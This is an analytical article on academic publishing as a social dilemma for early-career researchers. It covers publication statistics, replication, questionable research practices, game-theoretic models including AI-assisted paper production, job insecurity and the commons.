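# Publication pressure, early-career researchers and AI-assisted shortcuts: academic publishing as a social dilemma

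## How publications decide research careers

Researchers report their findings to one another through academic publishing, mostly as papers in journals and conference proceedings. These papers, together with preprints and shared data, make up the research record, on which later studies rely. Universities and funders also judge researchers mainly by their papers. Researchers' jobs, grants and promotions therefore depend on how much they publish and where. This dependence is called "publication pressure". In 2015 Jim Everett and Brian Earp argued that it creates a social dilemma, in which each researcher gains by acting against the common interest but all are worse off if everyone does so.

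Early-career researchers have the most to lose from a thin publication list. They are doctoral students, postdocs (researchers who have a doctorate and work on fixed-term contracts) and others who do not yet have a permanent post.

### From the doctorate to a permanent post

No national rule requires doctoral students in the United States to publish before they graduate, but most do. Scheitle, Stein and DiGregorio (2026), in *Graduate student publishing in the United States*, surveyed 1,712 graduate students in six disciplines in the autumn of 2025. Among those in their fifth year or later, about 80% had published at least one peer-reviewed article and about 20% had published five or more. Psychology students had published the most. Across all years of study, 21% of them had no article yet, compared with 52% in political science. Students who hoped for a research-intensive professorship had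 published roughly 30% more than those who preferred a teaching-intensive one, though early success may have encouraged that ambition as much as resulted from it.

Elsewhere publication can be a formal condition of the degree. Chinese universities usually require two or more articles in designated journals, according to *Narratives of quitting and quests for teaching reform*, and Kazakhstan has a national rule. Middle East Technical University (METU) in Turkey adopted its own requirement in February 2026. Under METU's *Publication Requirement for Doctoral Thesis Defense*, a student needs six points before the oral examination. An article in a journal from the top half of the rankings earns all six, but one from the third quarter earns only five and one from the bottom quarter four. Students who fall short can take up to four semesters of leave to earn the remaining points, according to METU's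 *Publication Requirement for Eligibility to Enter the PhD Thesis Defense*. India's university regulator, by contrast, dropped a national publication requirement in 2022. Sharma reported in *The Tribune* that the regulator's chair objected to a single rule for all fields because computer scientists prefer conferences to journals.

Few doctoral graduates go on to a permanent research post. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, looked for US doctoral graduates on the staff lists of American universities that award doctorates. Of the 6,475 natural scientists in their sample who graduated in 2015, 5.9% held a tenured or tenure-track position at such a university within five years. The share was 8.2% in engineering and 14.9% in the social sciences. These figures leave out posts abroad, posts at colleges without doctoral programmes and anyone hired later,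 so they understate how many graduates eventually find permanent academic work. Some students also prefer a career outside academia, including 36% of those whom Scheitle and colleagues surveyed.

The usual next step is a postdoc. In *Where postdoctoral journeys lead*, Duan, Memon and colleagues (2024) linked publication records to online CVs for 45,572 former postdocs in all disciplines and many countries. They found that 41% left academia after the postdoc. The true share may be higher, because the sample covers only people with a traceable CV and a simple path from postdoc to either a faculty job or an exit. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that only about 26% of academic postdocs in the life sciences get faculty jobs.

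In Duan and colleagues' data, postdocs who published faster than they had as students were more likely to become faculty. So were those who had a "hit", a paper among the 5% most cited in its field that year. Duan and colleagues call the effect of a hit dramatic, but the figures Youyou and Feng (2025) give for it in *Rethinking postdoc careers through the science of science* look more modest, with the chance of a faculty post rising from below 60% to above 65%. These correlations also don't establish that the papers led to the jobs, since a postdoc who has already decided to leave has little reason to keep writing.

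If the psychologist wins a tenure-track post, she spends several years on probation, after which the university either grants her tenure, a job for life, or lets her go. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines through this "up-or-out" decision. Publication rates climbed steeply along the tenure track and typically peaked in the year before tenure. This pattern held whether people earned tenure six or fourteen years after the doctorate, which suggests that the contract matters more than age or experience. After tenure, output stayed high in laboratory fields and fell in fields such as mathematics, economics and sociology. A larger share of papers became highly cited before tenure than after it, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which pressure lowers quality. But the sample includes only people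 who earned tenure, and citations are an imperfect measure of whether a finding is sound.

Publications still matter for promotion after tenure. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) examines 532 policies on promotion to full professor from 121 countries. When weighted by each country's number of researchers, 97% of the policies consider research outputs and about 62% explicitly consider the number of publications. Only 28% mention judging the quality of publications without relying on metrics. About 79% also consider the funding a candidate has won. Grant applications usually include the applicant's publication list, so a paper can count towards promotion both directly and through the funding it helped to win.

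Publication pressure also passes from advisers to students. Hong and colleagues found that students whose advisers had earned their own doctorates within the past ten years published more than students of senior advisers, and had 27.5% higher odds of a US faculty post than students of the most senior group. The gap in odds shrank when the analysis controlled for the students' publications during the doctorate, but it did not disappear in most fields.

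### How a paper reaches publication

A finished manuscript often appears first as a preprint, which its authors post publicly before any journal has assessed it. The best-known preprint server is arXiv, which serves mathematics, physics, computer science and neighbouring fields. Its moderators screen submissions for scientific content and relevance but do not referee them. Some authors also need an endorsement from an established contributor. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) describes how arXiv extended that requirement in late 2025 and January 2026, after unscientific submissions rose beyond what its staff could handle. Authors who post on arXiv must disclose significant use of AI-generated text, remain responsible for all of it, and may not list an AI system as an author.

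The authors then send the manuscript to a journal, where an editor reads it and may reject it at once. Otherwise, the editor asks researchers in the same field, usually two or three, to assess it, a process called peer review. The reviewers are commonly anonymous, and journals rarely pay them; they do the work as a service to the field, on top of their own research. They comment on the methods, the reasoning and the importance of the result, and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, but the editor makes the decision. Revision can take several rounds and many months, and if one journal rejects a paper, its authors usually try another. Computer science conferences follow a similar procedure, with one deadline for all submissions and one date for decisions.

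Reviewers mostly judge the authors' account of their work. They seldom rerun an analysis and almost never repeat an experiment, so they can catch a flawed argument more easily than a result that the authors selected from many. Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) explain in *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* that editors and reviewers have historically favoured new findings that support the authors' hypothesis over null results, meaning studies that detect no effect. This creates publication bias, where the research record contains too many positive findings while negative ones go unpublished.

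### Questionable practices, fabrication and error

An early-career researcher with a null result therefore has a problem that more work may not solve. Short of fraud, she can turn to questionable research practices, which make findings less reliable without fabricating data. A psychologist might measure several outcomes and report only the one that "worked", or check the results partway through and collect more data only if they disappoint. She might also present a surprising result as one she had predicted.

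Psychologists conventionally call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when no real effect exists. If a researcher tests a useless treatment on five unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If she reports only that outcome, readers will assume the risk of a false alarm was 5% when it was more than four times as high, even if every number in the paper is accurate.

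Fabrication is different because the data do not exist. In *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, Earp and Trafimow (2015) recall an eminent Dutch researcher who confessed in 2011 to making up data and whole experiments. His own students exposed him; neither peer review nor replication had done so. Honest error is different again, as when an assistant writes down the wrong number or a line of code drops some of the participants.

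Intent does not cleanly separate the three. Korbmacher and colleagues count a practice as questionable whether or not the researcher means to distort the data, and many psychologists admit in anonymous surveys to such practices, having learned them as normal procedure. Direction is often a better guide, because a slip can push a result either way, whereas questionable practices nearly always push it towards something publishable.

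### Replication and the crisis in psychology

Replication means repeating a study, normally with new data, to see whether the finding holds. Reproducing a result is a narrower check, in which someone reruns the original analysis on the original data. Psychology's replication crisis began in 2011, with the Dutch fraud and a paper by Daryl Bem that used accepted methods to produce apparent evidence that people can sense future events. Bem's paper led psychologists to question other findings based on the same methods. The Open Science Collaboration, a large network of researchers, then repeated 100 studies from three leading journals. The teams judged only 39% of the replications successful, though at least 89% should have succeeded if all the original effects were real. The effects were on average about half their original size. Korbmacher and colleagues also cite a later estimate that pools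 these studies with 207 other replications and puts the success rate at 64%, with effects about a third smaller than first reported. Earp and Trafimow stress that a single failure proves little, because the second team may have made a mistake or missed a condition that the effect needs, but it is harder to explain the overall pattern this way. Few psychologists had been running replications, because tenure committees and funders gave little credit for what looked like copying.

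### What generative AI can do in research

Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code, analyses or whole manuscripts on request, entered this system when the replication crisis was already well under way. Its most familiar use is for language tasks, such as correcting a researcher's English, translating a draft or shortening an abstract. Nee and colleagues cite an analysis of about 7.3 million articles from four large publishers in which text influenced by language models, broadly defined, rose from about 12% in 2023 to 57% in 2025. These figures measure wording, not whether researchers also used a model in their analysis.

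By late 2026, models can take on much of the rest of the work. They search the literature, turn a research question into code, carry out derivations, set up numerical experiments and write up the results. Progress has been especially visible in mathematics, where experts or software can check an answer. Google DeepMind reported a gold-medal-level score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The First Proof project has since given four AI systems ten research problems that were new to them, and expert graders passed at least one solution to seven of the problems.

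Models can also work as agents, running code, reading the output and choosing the next step without a person prompting each one. Nee and colleagues describe a system, reported in 2026, that generated research ideas, wrote and ran the code, analysed the experiments, and drafted and reviewed the manuscripts, all within bounded machine-learning tasks. Such a system needs no laboratory because machine-learning experiments are themselves programs. A psychology study still needs participants, but once the data are in, an agent can try one analysis after another and draft a paper around any of them.

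## The argument that academic publishing is a social dilemma

Psychologists who skip replications or report only the outcomes that worked may be acting sensibly given how universities hire. Saying that they face a social dilemma is a stronger claim, because the term has a definition that academic publishing may not meet.

The usual definition comes from Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, and has two conditions. Each person gets a higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the others do. Yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Dawes also writes the conditions as inequalities. In a group of N people, let D(m) be the payoff to a defector when m people cooperate, and C(m) the payoff to a cooperator when m people cooperate, herself included. A social dilemma then requires:

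- D(m) > C(m + 1), for every m from 0 to N − 1
- D(0) < C(N)

The "m + 1" counts the m cooperators plus the person who joins them. When the first inequality holds, game theorists call defection a dominant strategy, because it is the best reply to whatever the others do.

Most of Dawes's examples concern fuel, pollution and population, but one concerns academics. In that example, untenured assistant professors do best by publishing every article they can, however mediocre, because the committees that judge them never read the articles. The result is a mass of dubious information and an expectation that anyone worthwhile will have published 10 or 15 articles within five years of the doctorate. Dawes mentioned this example only in passing and gave no data.

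### A game with ten researchers

The conditions are easier to check in a small game with invented numbers. Ten researchers start with 10 points each. The points stand for what they want from their work, including a career and a research record they can build on. Each researcher either does careful work, with all the checking her claims need, or takes a shortcut, skipping some of that checking to publish sooner or more often. A researcher who takes a shortcut gains g = 3 points. Each shortcut also makes the research record slightly worse, and because all ten researchers rely on that record, each of them loses h = 0.5 points, including the one who took the shortcut.

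Suppose k of the other nine researchers take shortcuts. If the tenth works carefully, she ends with 10 − 0.5k points. If she takes a shortcut, she ends with 10 + 3 − 0.5(k + 1), which is 12.5 − 0.5k. The shortcut leaves her 2.5 points better off, whatever her colleagues do.

| Others who take shortcuts | Her points if she works carefully | Her points if she takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12.5 |
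| 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 8 |

If all ten follow this reasoning, each ends with 10 + 3 − 5 = 8 points instead of the 10 they could have had. No researcher can fix this alone, because one who goes back to careful work drops from 8 points to 5.5.

In general, one researcher's shortcut changes her own total by g − h, so she gains whenever g is greater than h. If all ten take shortcuts, each person's total changes by g − 10h, so everyone is worse off whenever 10h is greater than g. With h at 0.5, the game is a social dilemma for any g between 0.5 and 5. If a shortcut brought 6 points, all ten researchers would end at 11, and dropping the check would be a good idea. Some checks in real research are probably like this, taking more effort than catching the errors is worth. Publishing is therefore a social dilemma only if researchers gain by omitting checks and the resulting errors harm the whole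 field more than the omissions benefit it.

Dawes describes an experimental game of the same form, called "Take Some". Each of three players holds up a red or a blue poker chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3 but costs every player $1, so choosing red over blue has a g of 2 and an h of 1. Each player ends up with $1 if all three choose blue and nothing if all three choose red.

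Real fields have thousands of members rather than ten, so each author bears only a tiny share of the harm from one weak paper, and the first condition holds for almost any private gain. The second condition depends on the total harm, which is much harder to estimate. *Scientific Disintegrity as a Public Bad* lists some of the harms of sloppy science: all scientists find it harder to get a hearing in society, to persuade policy makers to fund research, and to lead fulfilling academic lives. These losses are hard to compare with the value of a postdoc's next contract.

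Now suppose that one of the ten has tenure. An extra paper does little for her career, so g falls to 0.4. A shortcut would change her total by 0.4 − 0.5, a loss of 0.1, so careful work is better for her whatever her colleagues do. The shortcut would damage the record as much as before, but her private gain from it is smaller, which illustrates why the dilemma may be worst early in a career. The figure of 0.4 is too low for many tenured researchers, though, because they still compete for grants and promotion.

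Early-career researchers don't always lose in a mixed group. If five juniors take shortcuts while five tenured colleagues work carefully, the juniors end with 10.5 points each and the seniors with 7.5. The juniors do better than if everyone were careful, and the seniors do worse. The juniors also do worse if there are at least seven of them taking shortcuts (seven would end with 9.5 each). That seems the more realistic case in fields where doctoral students and postdocs do most of the research.

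### Everett and Earp's argument about replication

Everett and Earp (2015), in *A tragedy of the (academic) commons*, applied Dawes's definition to social psychology while they were early-career researchers. They argue that everyone in the field benefits when someone carefully repeats a key study, because psychologists then know how much confidence to place in it. But a replication takes time and money away from the researcher's own ideas. It is also harder to publish than an original study, and colleagues tend to regard it as "bricklaying", so it brings less recognition and less grant money. A tenured professor can withstand these losses, but an early-career researcher who publishes too few novel studies soon after her doctorate may fail to find work as a scientist. Everett and Earp conclude that appeals to individual researchers will not be enough, and propose making a replication a condition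 of the doctorate in psychology.

In their example, defecting means leaving something undone. A psychologist who declines to repeat someone else's study leaves a check that the field needs to other people, although she has not omitted a check from her own paper. This resembles a second game in Dawes's review, "Give Some", in which each of five players either keeps $8 or gives $3 to each of the other four. Each player ends with $12 if all five give, but only $8 if all keep. Whatever the others do, a player ends with $8 more by keeping the money than by giving it, so both of Dawes's conditions hold.

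Replications do not fit this game perfectly, because a second replication of the same finding is usually worth less than the first. A psychologist who plans to build her next three experiments on a study that nobody has repeated may have a selfish reason to repeat it herself, in which case Dawes's first condition would fail for her. But because a second replication is worth less, people also have a reason to wait for someone else to do the first. Verbeck (2018), in *The Inspection Game in Science*, models a researcher who publishes a possibly faulty result for a large readership to scrutinise. Checking may be a public good here, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped. If so, the volume of undetected faulty research can rise with the number of interested readers, intuitively because each reader has more people to leave the job to.

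Few researchers dispute that replications are useful. *Towards open, reliable, and transparent ecology and evolutionary biology* reports general agreement on this among ecologists and evolutionary biologists. Everett and Earp's "everyone" is a slight overstatement, because a psychologist is worse off when her best-known result fails to replicate. The argument can still hold if she gains more from being able to trust other people's findings than she loses from the failure of her own. It may not hold for someone whose reputation rests on a single fragile effect.

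The premise that replications earn little credit also has support. *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* compares the recent crisis with one several decades earlier and finds that researchers made this complaint in both. When psychologists submitted failed replications of Daryl Bem's precognition study to the journal that had published it, the editor, Eliot Smith, rejected them without review, explaining that the journal did not publish replications, "whether successful or unsuccessful". Replications have since become easier to publish, and Everett and Earp themselves point to online journals such as *PLoS ONE* that accept sound studies regardless of novelty. Hiring committees may still give such papers little weight.

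In ecology and evolutionary biology, fewer than one published study in 2,000 is a close replication, although researchers generally agree that replications are worthwhile. *Towards open, reliable, and transparent ecology and evolutionary biology* treats this gap as a problem of incentives. Incentives probably explain much of the gap, but some ecological studies, such as those of isolated populations, are also very hard to repeat.

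Everett and Earp have the least evidence for their most important premise, that an early-career researcher can lose her career by doing replications. They argue that while a young psychologist works on a replication, rivals on the same "rung of the ladder" can work on novel experiments. The correlations between publishing and faculty jobs among former postdocs fit this argument, but they do not show whether people who did replications fared worse than people who did not. A well-executed replication of a famous study might even help a young researcher become known. Everett and Earp had themselves published an attempt to replicate the "Macbeth effect" (the idea that guilt makes people want to wash) a year before their paper.

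The case for a dilemma also rests on the timing of publication, not just on replication. In *Analyzing the publish-or-perish paradigm with game theory*, Erren, Shaw and Morfeld argue that science would benefit if researchers waited until their results were more complete, but that under "rather weak assumptions" the decision is a prisoner's dilemma, the two-person version of Dawes's problem. They suggest reviving the *pli cacheté*, a sealed envelope from the 1700s that let a researcher prove a discovery was hers before she published it. Leiden Madtrics' *Academic publishing*, a blog post, also uses the prisoner's dilemma and adds that predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and do little or no reviewing, make it worse. In the ten-researcher game, predatory journals would raise g, because a weak paper would nearly always find a publisher.

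### Whether researchers care enough about the truth

Many researchers would feel bad about publishing a result they had not properly checked, and the game as described so far leaves this out. Dawes distinguishes payoffs, such as money and job security, from utilities, which also include conscience, social norms and concern for other people. A situation can meet both conditions for a social dilemma in its payoffs and still not be a dilemma for the people in it, if their other motives outweigh the gain from defecting.

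In the ten-researcher game, those motives would have to be fairly strong. If careful work gives an early-career researcher satisfaction worth v points, she still does better by taking a shortcut unless v is more than 2.5, a quarter of what she started with. Suppose instead that she counts each point a colleague loses as a fraction *a* of a point she loses herself. The nine others lose 4.5 points in total from her shortcut, so she will work carefully only if 0.5 + 4.5*a* exceeds 3. She would have to care about each colleague at least 56% as much as she cares about herself. Some people may well care that much. The tenured researcher with a g of 0.4 needs no such motive to work carefully.

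*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which authors can enter a lottery that rejects some manuscripts at random before review. Anyone who enters risks losing a publication, but the lottery leaves reviewers with fewer papers, so they can assess the remaining ones better. The game has an equilibrium (a pattern of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone) in which authors enter voluntarily because they care about the literature they read as well as the papers they publish. This result shows that caring about good science can change the outcome of such a game, but it does not show how much real scientists care.

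Everett and Earp believe that most psychologists, including young ones, already care about advancing the science. They take this as a reason to give up on exhortation, since more appeals to conscience are unlikely to help if researchers care and still don't do replications.

A recent project in sports science gives some support to the view that researchers respond to more than payoffs in Dawes's sense. According to *Reflections on Conducting a Large Replication Project in Sports and Exercise Science*, 189 researchers expressed interest in taking part, and 29 collaborators completed replications. The organisers offered no reward beyond the experience and the usual credit for a publication. Expressing interest takes almost no effort, so the first number is weak evidence of how strongly people felt, and practical obstacles as well as career pressure kept people from finishing. Still, if only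 those payoffs mattered, one would expect nobody to have done the work.

Laboratory experiments also show more cooperation than payoffs alone would predict. Dawes and two colleagues had groups of eight people play a dilemma game once for real money. Each player received $2.50 if everyone cooperated and nothing if everyone defected. About 30% cooperated when they could not talk beforehand, 32% after ten minutes of conversation about an unrelated topic, and 72% after ten minutes discussing the dilemma itself.

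It would be a mistake to apply that figure to academic publishing. Dawes calls such experiments "lousy simulations" of the large dilemmas that people worry about. In the most careful comparison Dawes found, players cooperated less as groups grew from three to six to nine, and a discipline is far larger. Players also cooperated more when others could see their choices, but readers usually can't see which checks an author left out. Dawes also thinks that most people will trade off moral concerns against money or survival, so cooperation must not require them to sacrifice too much. If so, love of the truth will deter shortcuts less reliably in a postdoc whose contract is about to end than in a tenured professor.

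### If careful work pays once most people do it

Dawes also reviews three studies that asked players what they expected others to do. In all three, players who expected cooperation were much more likely to cooperate. The correlation may arise partly because people who intend to defect assume that everyone else will too. But it raises the possibility that researchers take shortcuts mainly because they think their competitors do, and would be happy to stop if the others stopped too.

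If their payoffs also worked that way, academic publishing would be a coordination game, in which each person does best by matching what most others do. A small change turns the ten-researcher game into one. Suppose that careful colleagues notice missing checks and refuse to give credit for the paper. A shortcut then still brings 3 points when most people take shortcuts, but nothing when at least six of the other nine work carefully. If everyone is careful, a researcher who takes a shortcut falls from 10 points to 9.5. If everyone takes shortcuts, one who works carefully still falls from 8 to 5.5. Both situations are stable, and Dawes's first condition no longer holds.

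Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) develop a model with this structure in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. Authors choose between exploratory research and easier research aimed at getting accepted. Reviewers choose between assessing papers carefully and relying on superficial signs of merit, which Liu and colleagues call proxy assessment. Each side's choice affects the other's incentives. Proxy assessment rewards acceptance-oriented papers, and as more of these papers are submitted, careful reviewing becomes more burdensome.

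Liu and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with numbers they chose, not estimates from data. With these numbers, the advantage to an author of acceptance-oriented work over exploratory research is −0.1 + 0.4y, where y is the share of reviews that rely on proxies. Exploratory research is therefore the better choice for an author only while that share is below 25%. Reviewers switch to proxies once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work. The community ends up in one of two stable states, depending on where it starts and how fast each side adjusts. Authors get the same number of papers accepted in both, but the scientific value of those papers is 40% lower in the state with acceptance-oriented work and proxy reviews.

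Whether this model is a coordination game or something closer to a dilemma depends on whether acceptance-oriented work loses its author more under careful review than it saves. Under careful review, an acceptance-oriented paper is 20 percentage points less likely to be accepted, a loss of 0.2 to its author, but producing it saves 0.1, which leaves the −0.1. If the saving were 0.3 instead, authors would do better with acceptance-oriented work even when every reviewer was careful, and they would no longer have any reason to wait for reviewers to improve.

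In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, Pal and Park (2026) find a similar trap in the academic job market. Early-career applicants choose between studying their field deeply and studying it shallowly while using AI to produce papers. A department sees only an applicant's publication list and whether she passes a test of understanding, such as an interview. Applicants who understand the field always pass, and those who don't understand it fail with probability τ.

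Consider an able applicant who would produce many papers either way. If departments hire applicants who have many papers and pass the interview, deep study earns her the value of the job, W, minus the extra effort of studying, δ. Shallow study gets her the job only if she passes by luck, which is worth (1 − τ)W on average. Deep study is therefore at least as good for her when τW is at least δ. In one of Pal and Park's examples, with W = 1, τ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, deep study brings 0.8 and shallow study 0.1. But if departments believe that nobody studies deeply, they will attribute every pass to luck and reject her, so her extra effort is wasted. Both patterns sustain themselves, and no single applicant or department can shift the market. If departments value papers enough to hire on output alone, shallow study is the only equilibrium, however accurate the interview.

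In a coordination game, a temporary push for reform can have a lasting effect once enough people have changed. In a strict social dilemma, people go back to shortcuts as soon as the push ends, because shortcuts benefit individuals even when nearly everyone else is careful. Everett and Earp define the problem as a strict dilemma, but they also hope that prestigious doctoral programmes could start requiring replications voluntarily and that others would follow until the practice reached a "critical mass". This hope seems at odds with their definition. It makes more sense if careful work starts to benefit individual researchers as it spreads, perhaps because replications acquire prestige. Formal models can't determine which game describes a particular field. That depends on how shortcuts affect a researcher's career when most others in the field are careful, which probably differs between fields.

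### If researchers compete for a fixed number of posts

In the original game, a shortcut creates 3 points for its author, as if each extra paper created an extra job. But departments usually have a fixed number of posts to fill, so the job market is a contest in which the others' chances get worse when one candidate improves hers.

The ten-researcher game becomes a contest if the author's 3 points come from her nine rivals, who each lose a third of a point. She still gains 2.5 points from a shortcut after her own share of the harm, whatever the others do. But if all ten take shortcuts, each gains 3 points from the others and loses 3 points to them. Nobody's chances of a job improve and the record is still damaged, so everyone ends with 10 − 5 = 5 points, rather than 8 as in the original game.

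A contest like this still meets both of Dawes's conditions, and more easily than the original game. The private gains cancel, so any harm to the record leaves everyone worse off, and g no longer has an upper limit. Everett and Earp's talk of rivals on the same rung and Dawes's remark that the flood of articles raises the number that committees expect both fit this reading well. Everett and Earp also call the choice between replication and original work "zero-sum", but they mean the division of a researcher's own time.

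Competition need not lead to careless work, however. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models competition among aspiring doctoral students and describes a "rat race" for a fixed number of prestigious publication slots. As researchers become more productive, journals demand longer and more technically complex papers with more robustness checks, so everyone works harder for the same chance of success. The waste comes from too much visible effort rather than too little checking. Whether a contest produces excess effort or careless work presumably depends on what the judges can see.

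Competition can also have benefits. In *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, Gross and Bergstrom (2025) study a contest in which researchers choose how risky a project to attempt. Riskier projects fail more often but are more valuable when they succeed, and only the most valuable results win prizes. In a large field with prizes for a quarter of the researchers, everyone chooses projects with a one-in-four chance of success. A safer project would rank too low to win, and a riskier one would fail too often. Gross and Bergstrom think this pressure to take risks usefully counteracts other incentives that favour cautious, incremental research.

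They also distinguish career stages, much as Everett and Earp do. Junior researchers who want a faculty job have to enter the contest, while tenured researchers can opt out and publish in a less competitive journal. If a paper in the elite journal is worth twice as much as one in the ordinary journal, and the elite journal has room for a quarter of the field, half of the researchers compete with projects that have an even chance of success, and the other half choose the ordinary journal.

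In this model, nobody can pass off a failed project as a success. Real junior researchers can, and when three out of four of them end up with a null result and nothing to show a hiring committee, the temptation to find something publishable in the data must be strong. Competition that encourages bold projects could therefore also make shortcuts more valuable, although Gross and Bergstrom do not model this.

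### Insecure work as the underlying problem

If shortcuts are so valuable to a junior researcher because posts are scarce, one might ask why the argument starts with her choices rather than with the scarcity. In *Replication and Reproduction*, Callard (2022) raises a similar objection to debates about the replication crisis in general, without naming Everett and Earp. Callard argues that participants in these debates talk a lot about research culture and incentives but little about employment. Universities increasingly rely on fixed-term staff, and Callard cites a 2018 survey suggesting that only about 15% of US postdocs go on to tenure-track positions.

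Callard thinks that writing about "the psychologist" who needs better incentives hides large differences in power. A principal investigator can decide to run a replication, but a research assistant on a zero-hours contract usually can't. The ten-researcher game makes the same simplification, since all ten players choose freely and differ at most in g. Even writers who notice job insecurity tend to treat it as an incentive problem. Korbmacher and colleagues, for example, list the search for career stability under misaligned incentives, among the structural causes of low replicability. Another of Callard's examples is the philosopher Felipe Romero's proposal to create permanent-track posts for researchers who would only do replications. Romero discusses how tenure guidelines would have to change, but not the pressures on funding for research posts of any kind.

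On a strong version of this view, insecure academic labour is the underlying cause of the social dilemma. Callard is more cautious and presents much of the connection as a question for further research.

The best reply is that insecurity and the dilemma are parts of the same explanation. Everett and Earp's argument depends on the difference between a researcher who might lose her career and one who can't. Callard helps explain that difference, or in terms of the game, why g is 3 for one person and 0.4 for another. A 2020 study of UK research, which Callard cites, found that precarious contracts can damage research integrity by distorting incentives. More secure contracts would then be a structural solution in Everett and Earp's sense, because they would change the payoffs.

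But security alone might not be enough. In the game, lowering g from 3 to 1 changes nobody's behaviour, because a shortcut remains advantageous until g falls below 0.5. During the earlier crisis, psychologists complained that replications earned no credit, long before the financial crash of 2007–2008 that Callard associates with worsening conditions. (Callard does not claim that the crash created the problem, or that academic work was secure before it.) A psychologist with a permanent job would still have little professional reason to spend a year repeating someone else's experiment if neither journals nor promotion committees valued the result.

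Callard's point is a stronger objection to the hope that better rules will also make early careers less precarious. If all ten researchers in the contest were made to work carefully, each would get 10 points instead of 5, because the record would be sound. But the number of posts would stay the same, and so would the number of people who have to leave.

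## What researchers share and how it can be damaged

In the ten-researcher game, each shortcut took half a point from every member of the field, but the rules did not define what they lost. The title of Everett and Earp's paper suggests an answer by describing the replication crisis as a tragedy of the academic commons. A commons is a shared resource that is hard to close off, and one person's use of it can leave less for others. Researchers share some resources like this, but a published replication is a different kind of good, and the difference affects which remedies could work.

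### Pastures and irrigation systems

The best-known example of a commons is the imaginary pasture in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968). The pasture is open to all, and each herdsman decides how many cattle to keep. An extra animal brings its owner a gain of nearly 1. It also adds to the overgrazing, a loss of 1, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so the owner bears only a fraction of it. Each herdsman therefore adds another animal, and then another. With these numbers, a single extra animal leaves the group only slightly worse off, but the herds keep growing on a pasture of fixed size, and the repeated additions lead to ruin.

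Hardin's essay was mainly about population growth and argued for compulsory limits on it. *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) explains that Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience and thought a shared resource could be saved only if a government regulated its use or turned it into private property.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing that users themselves often find another way. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), describes a comparison of published case studies in which 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. In the self-organised systems her group studied, users had made rules about who could take how much, and they watched one another and punished people who broke the rules. These systems may not be typical, because her team had to screen more than 500 case studies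 to find a small number with enough detail to compare, but they show that ruin isn't inevitable. Hardin later conceded, in an essay posted online by the Garrett Hardin Society, that his original paper should have specified an "unmanaged" commons.

Ostrom also found conditions under which Hardin's prediction holds up well. In one series of experiments, eight players divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return depended on how much everyone put in. The players would have earned much more by putting a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource than by putting in the 64 that game theory predicted. Players who couldn't talk to one another put in even more than 64. When players could talk face to face, they put in less and earned more, although nothing enforced their promises.

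In a small field, specialists who meet at the same workshop every year probably know who submits constantly and who never agrees to review. In a large discipline, most authors are strangers to one another, and anonymous reviewing hides who does the reviewing.

### Why reading a paper does not use it up

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as when a cow eats grass, and non-rival if it doesn't. They also consider how hard it is to keep people from using the good. Together, these two distinctions give four types of goods, although Ostrom treats both as matters of degree.

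| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Commons, such as a fishery or reviewers' time | Public good, such as a weather forecast or an openly published finding |
| Easy to keep people out | Private good, such as food or a laboratory's chemicals | Toll good, such as a theatre or an article behind a paywall |

An obvious objection to talk of an academic commons is that nobody uses up a paper by reading it, and Ostrom herself lists knowledge as a public good. Levine, in a chapter on knowledge as a commons, quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that someone who receives an idea from him gains instruction "without lessening mine". Pollock likewise insists in *The Knowledge Commons is Different* that shared knowledge differs fundamentally from a traditional commons. Heavy use ruins a pasture but may make a finding more valuable, because more people test it and build on it. The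 usual worry about ideas is that people will produce too few of them, since anyone can benefit without contributing. Frischmann and colleagues think this worry is often exaggerated, because free use of earlier ideas also helps people come up with new ones.

The objection is correct about reading and ideas. But Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, point out that scholarly information also includes artifacts, such as articles and databases, and the facilities that store them, such as libraries. These can have limits that ideas lack. Two people can't borrow the same printed volume at once, though any number can download the same file. More importantly for publication pressure, researchers also add to the record, and each addition takes up other people's time and may mislead them.

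### What can run out or get worse

Of the resources researchers share, reviewers' time is most like the grass in Hardin's pasture. A reviewer who spends an hour on one manuscript can't spend it on another or on her own experiments. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, describe reviewers' attention as a finite budget whose depletion harms others. They cite an estimate that the volume of scientific publishing grew by about 47% between 2016 and 2022. An editor can protect reviewers by rejecting weak papers at once, but the author can then send the paper to another journal, and many journals draw on the same reviewers. Much of the harm falls on other authors, who wait longer or get a hurried report. This damage is fairly easy to reverse. Reviewers have new hours every month, so the resource should recover if submissions fall, though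 perhaps more slowly if overworked reviewers have got into the habit of declining.

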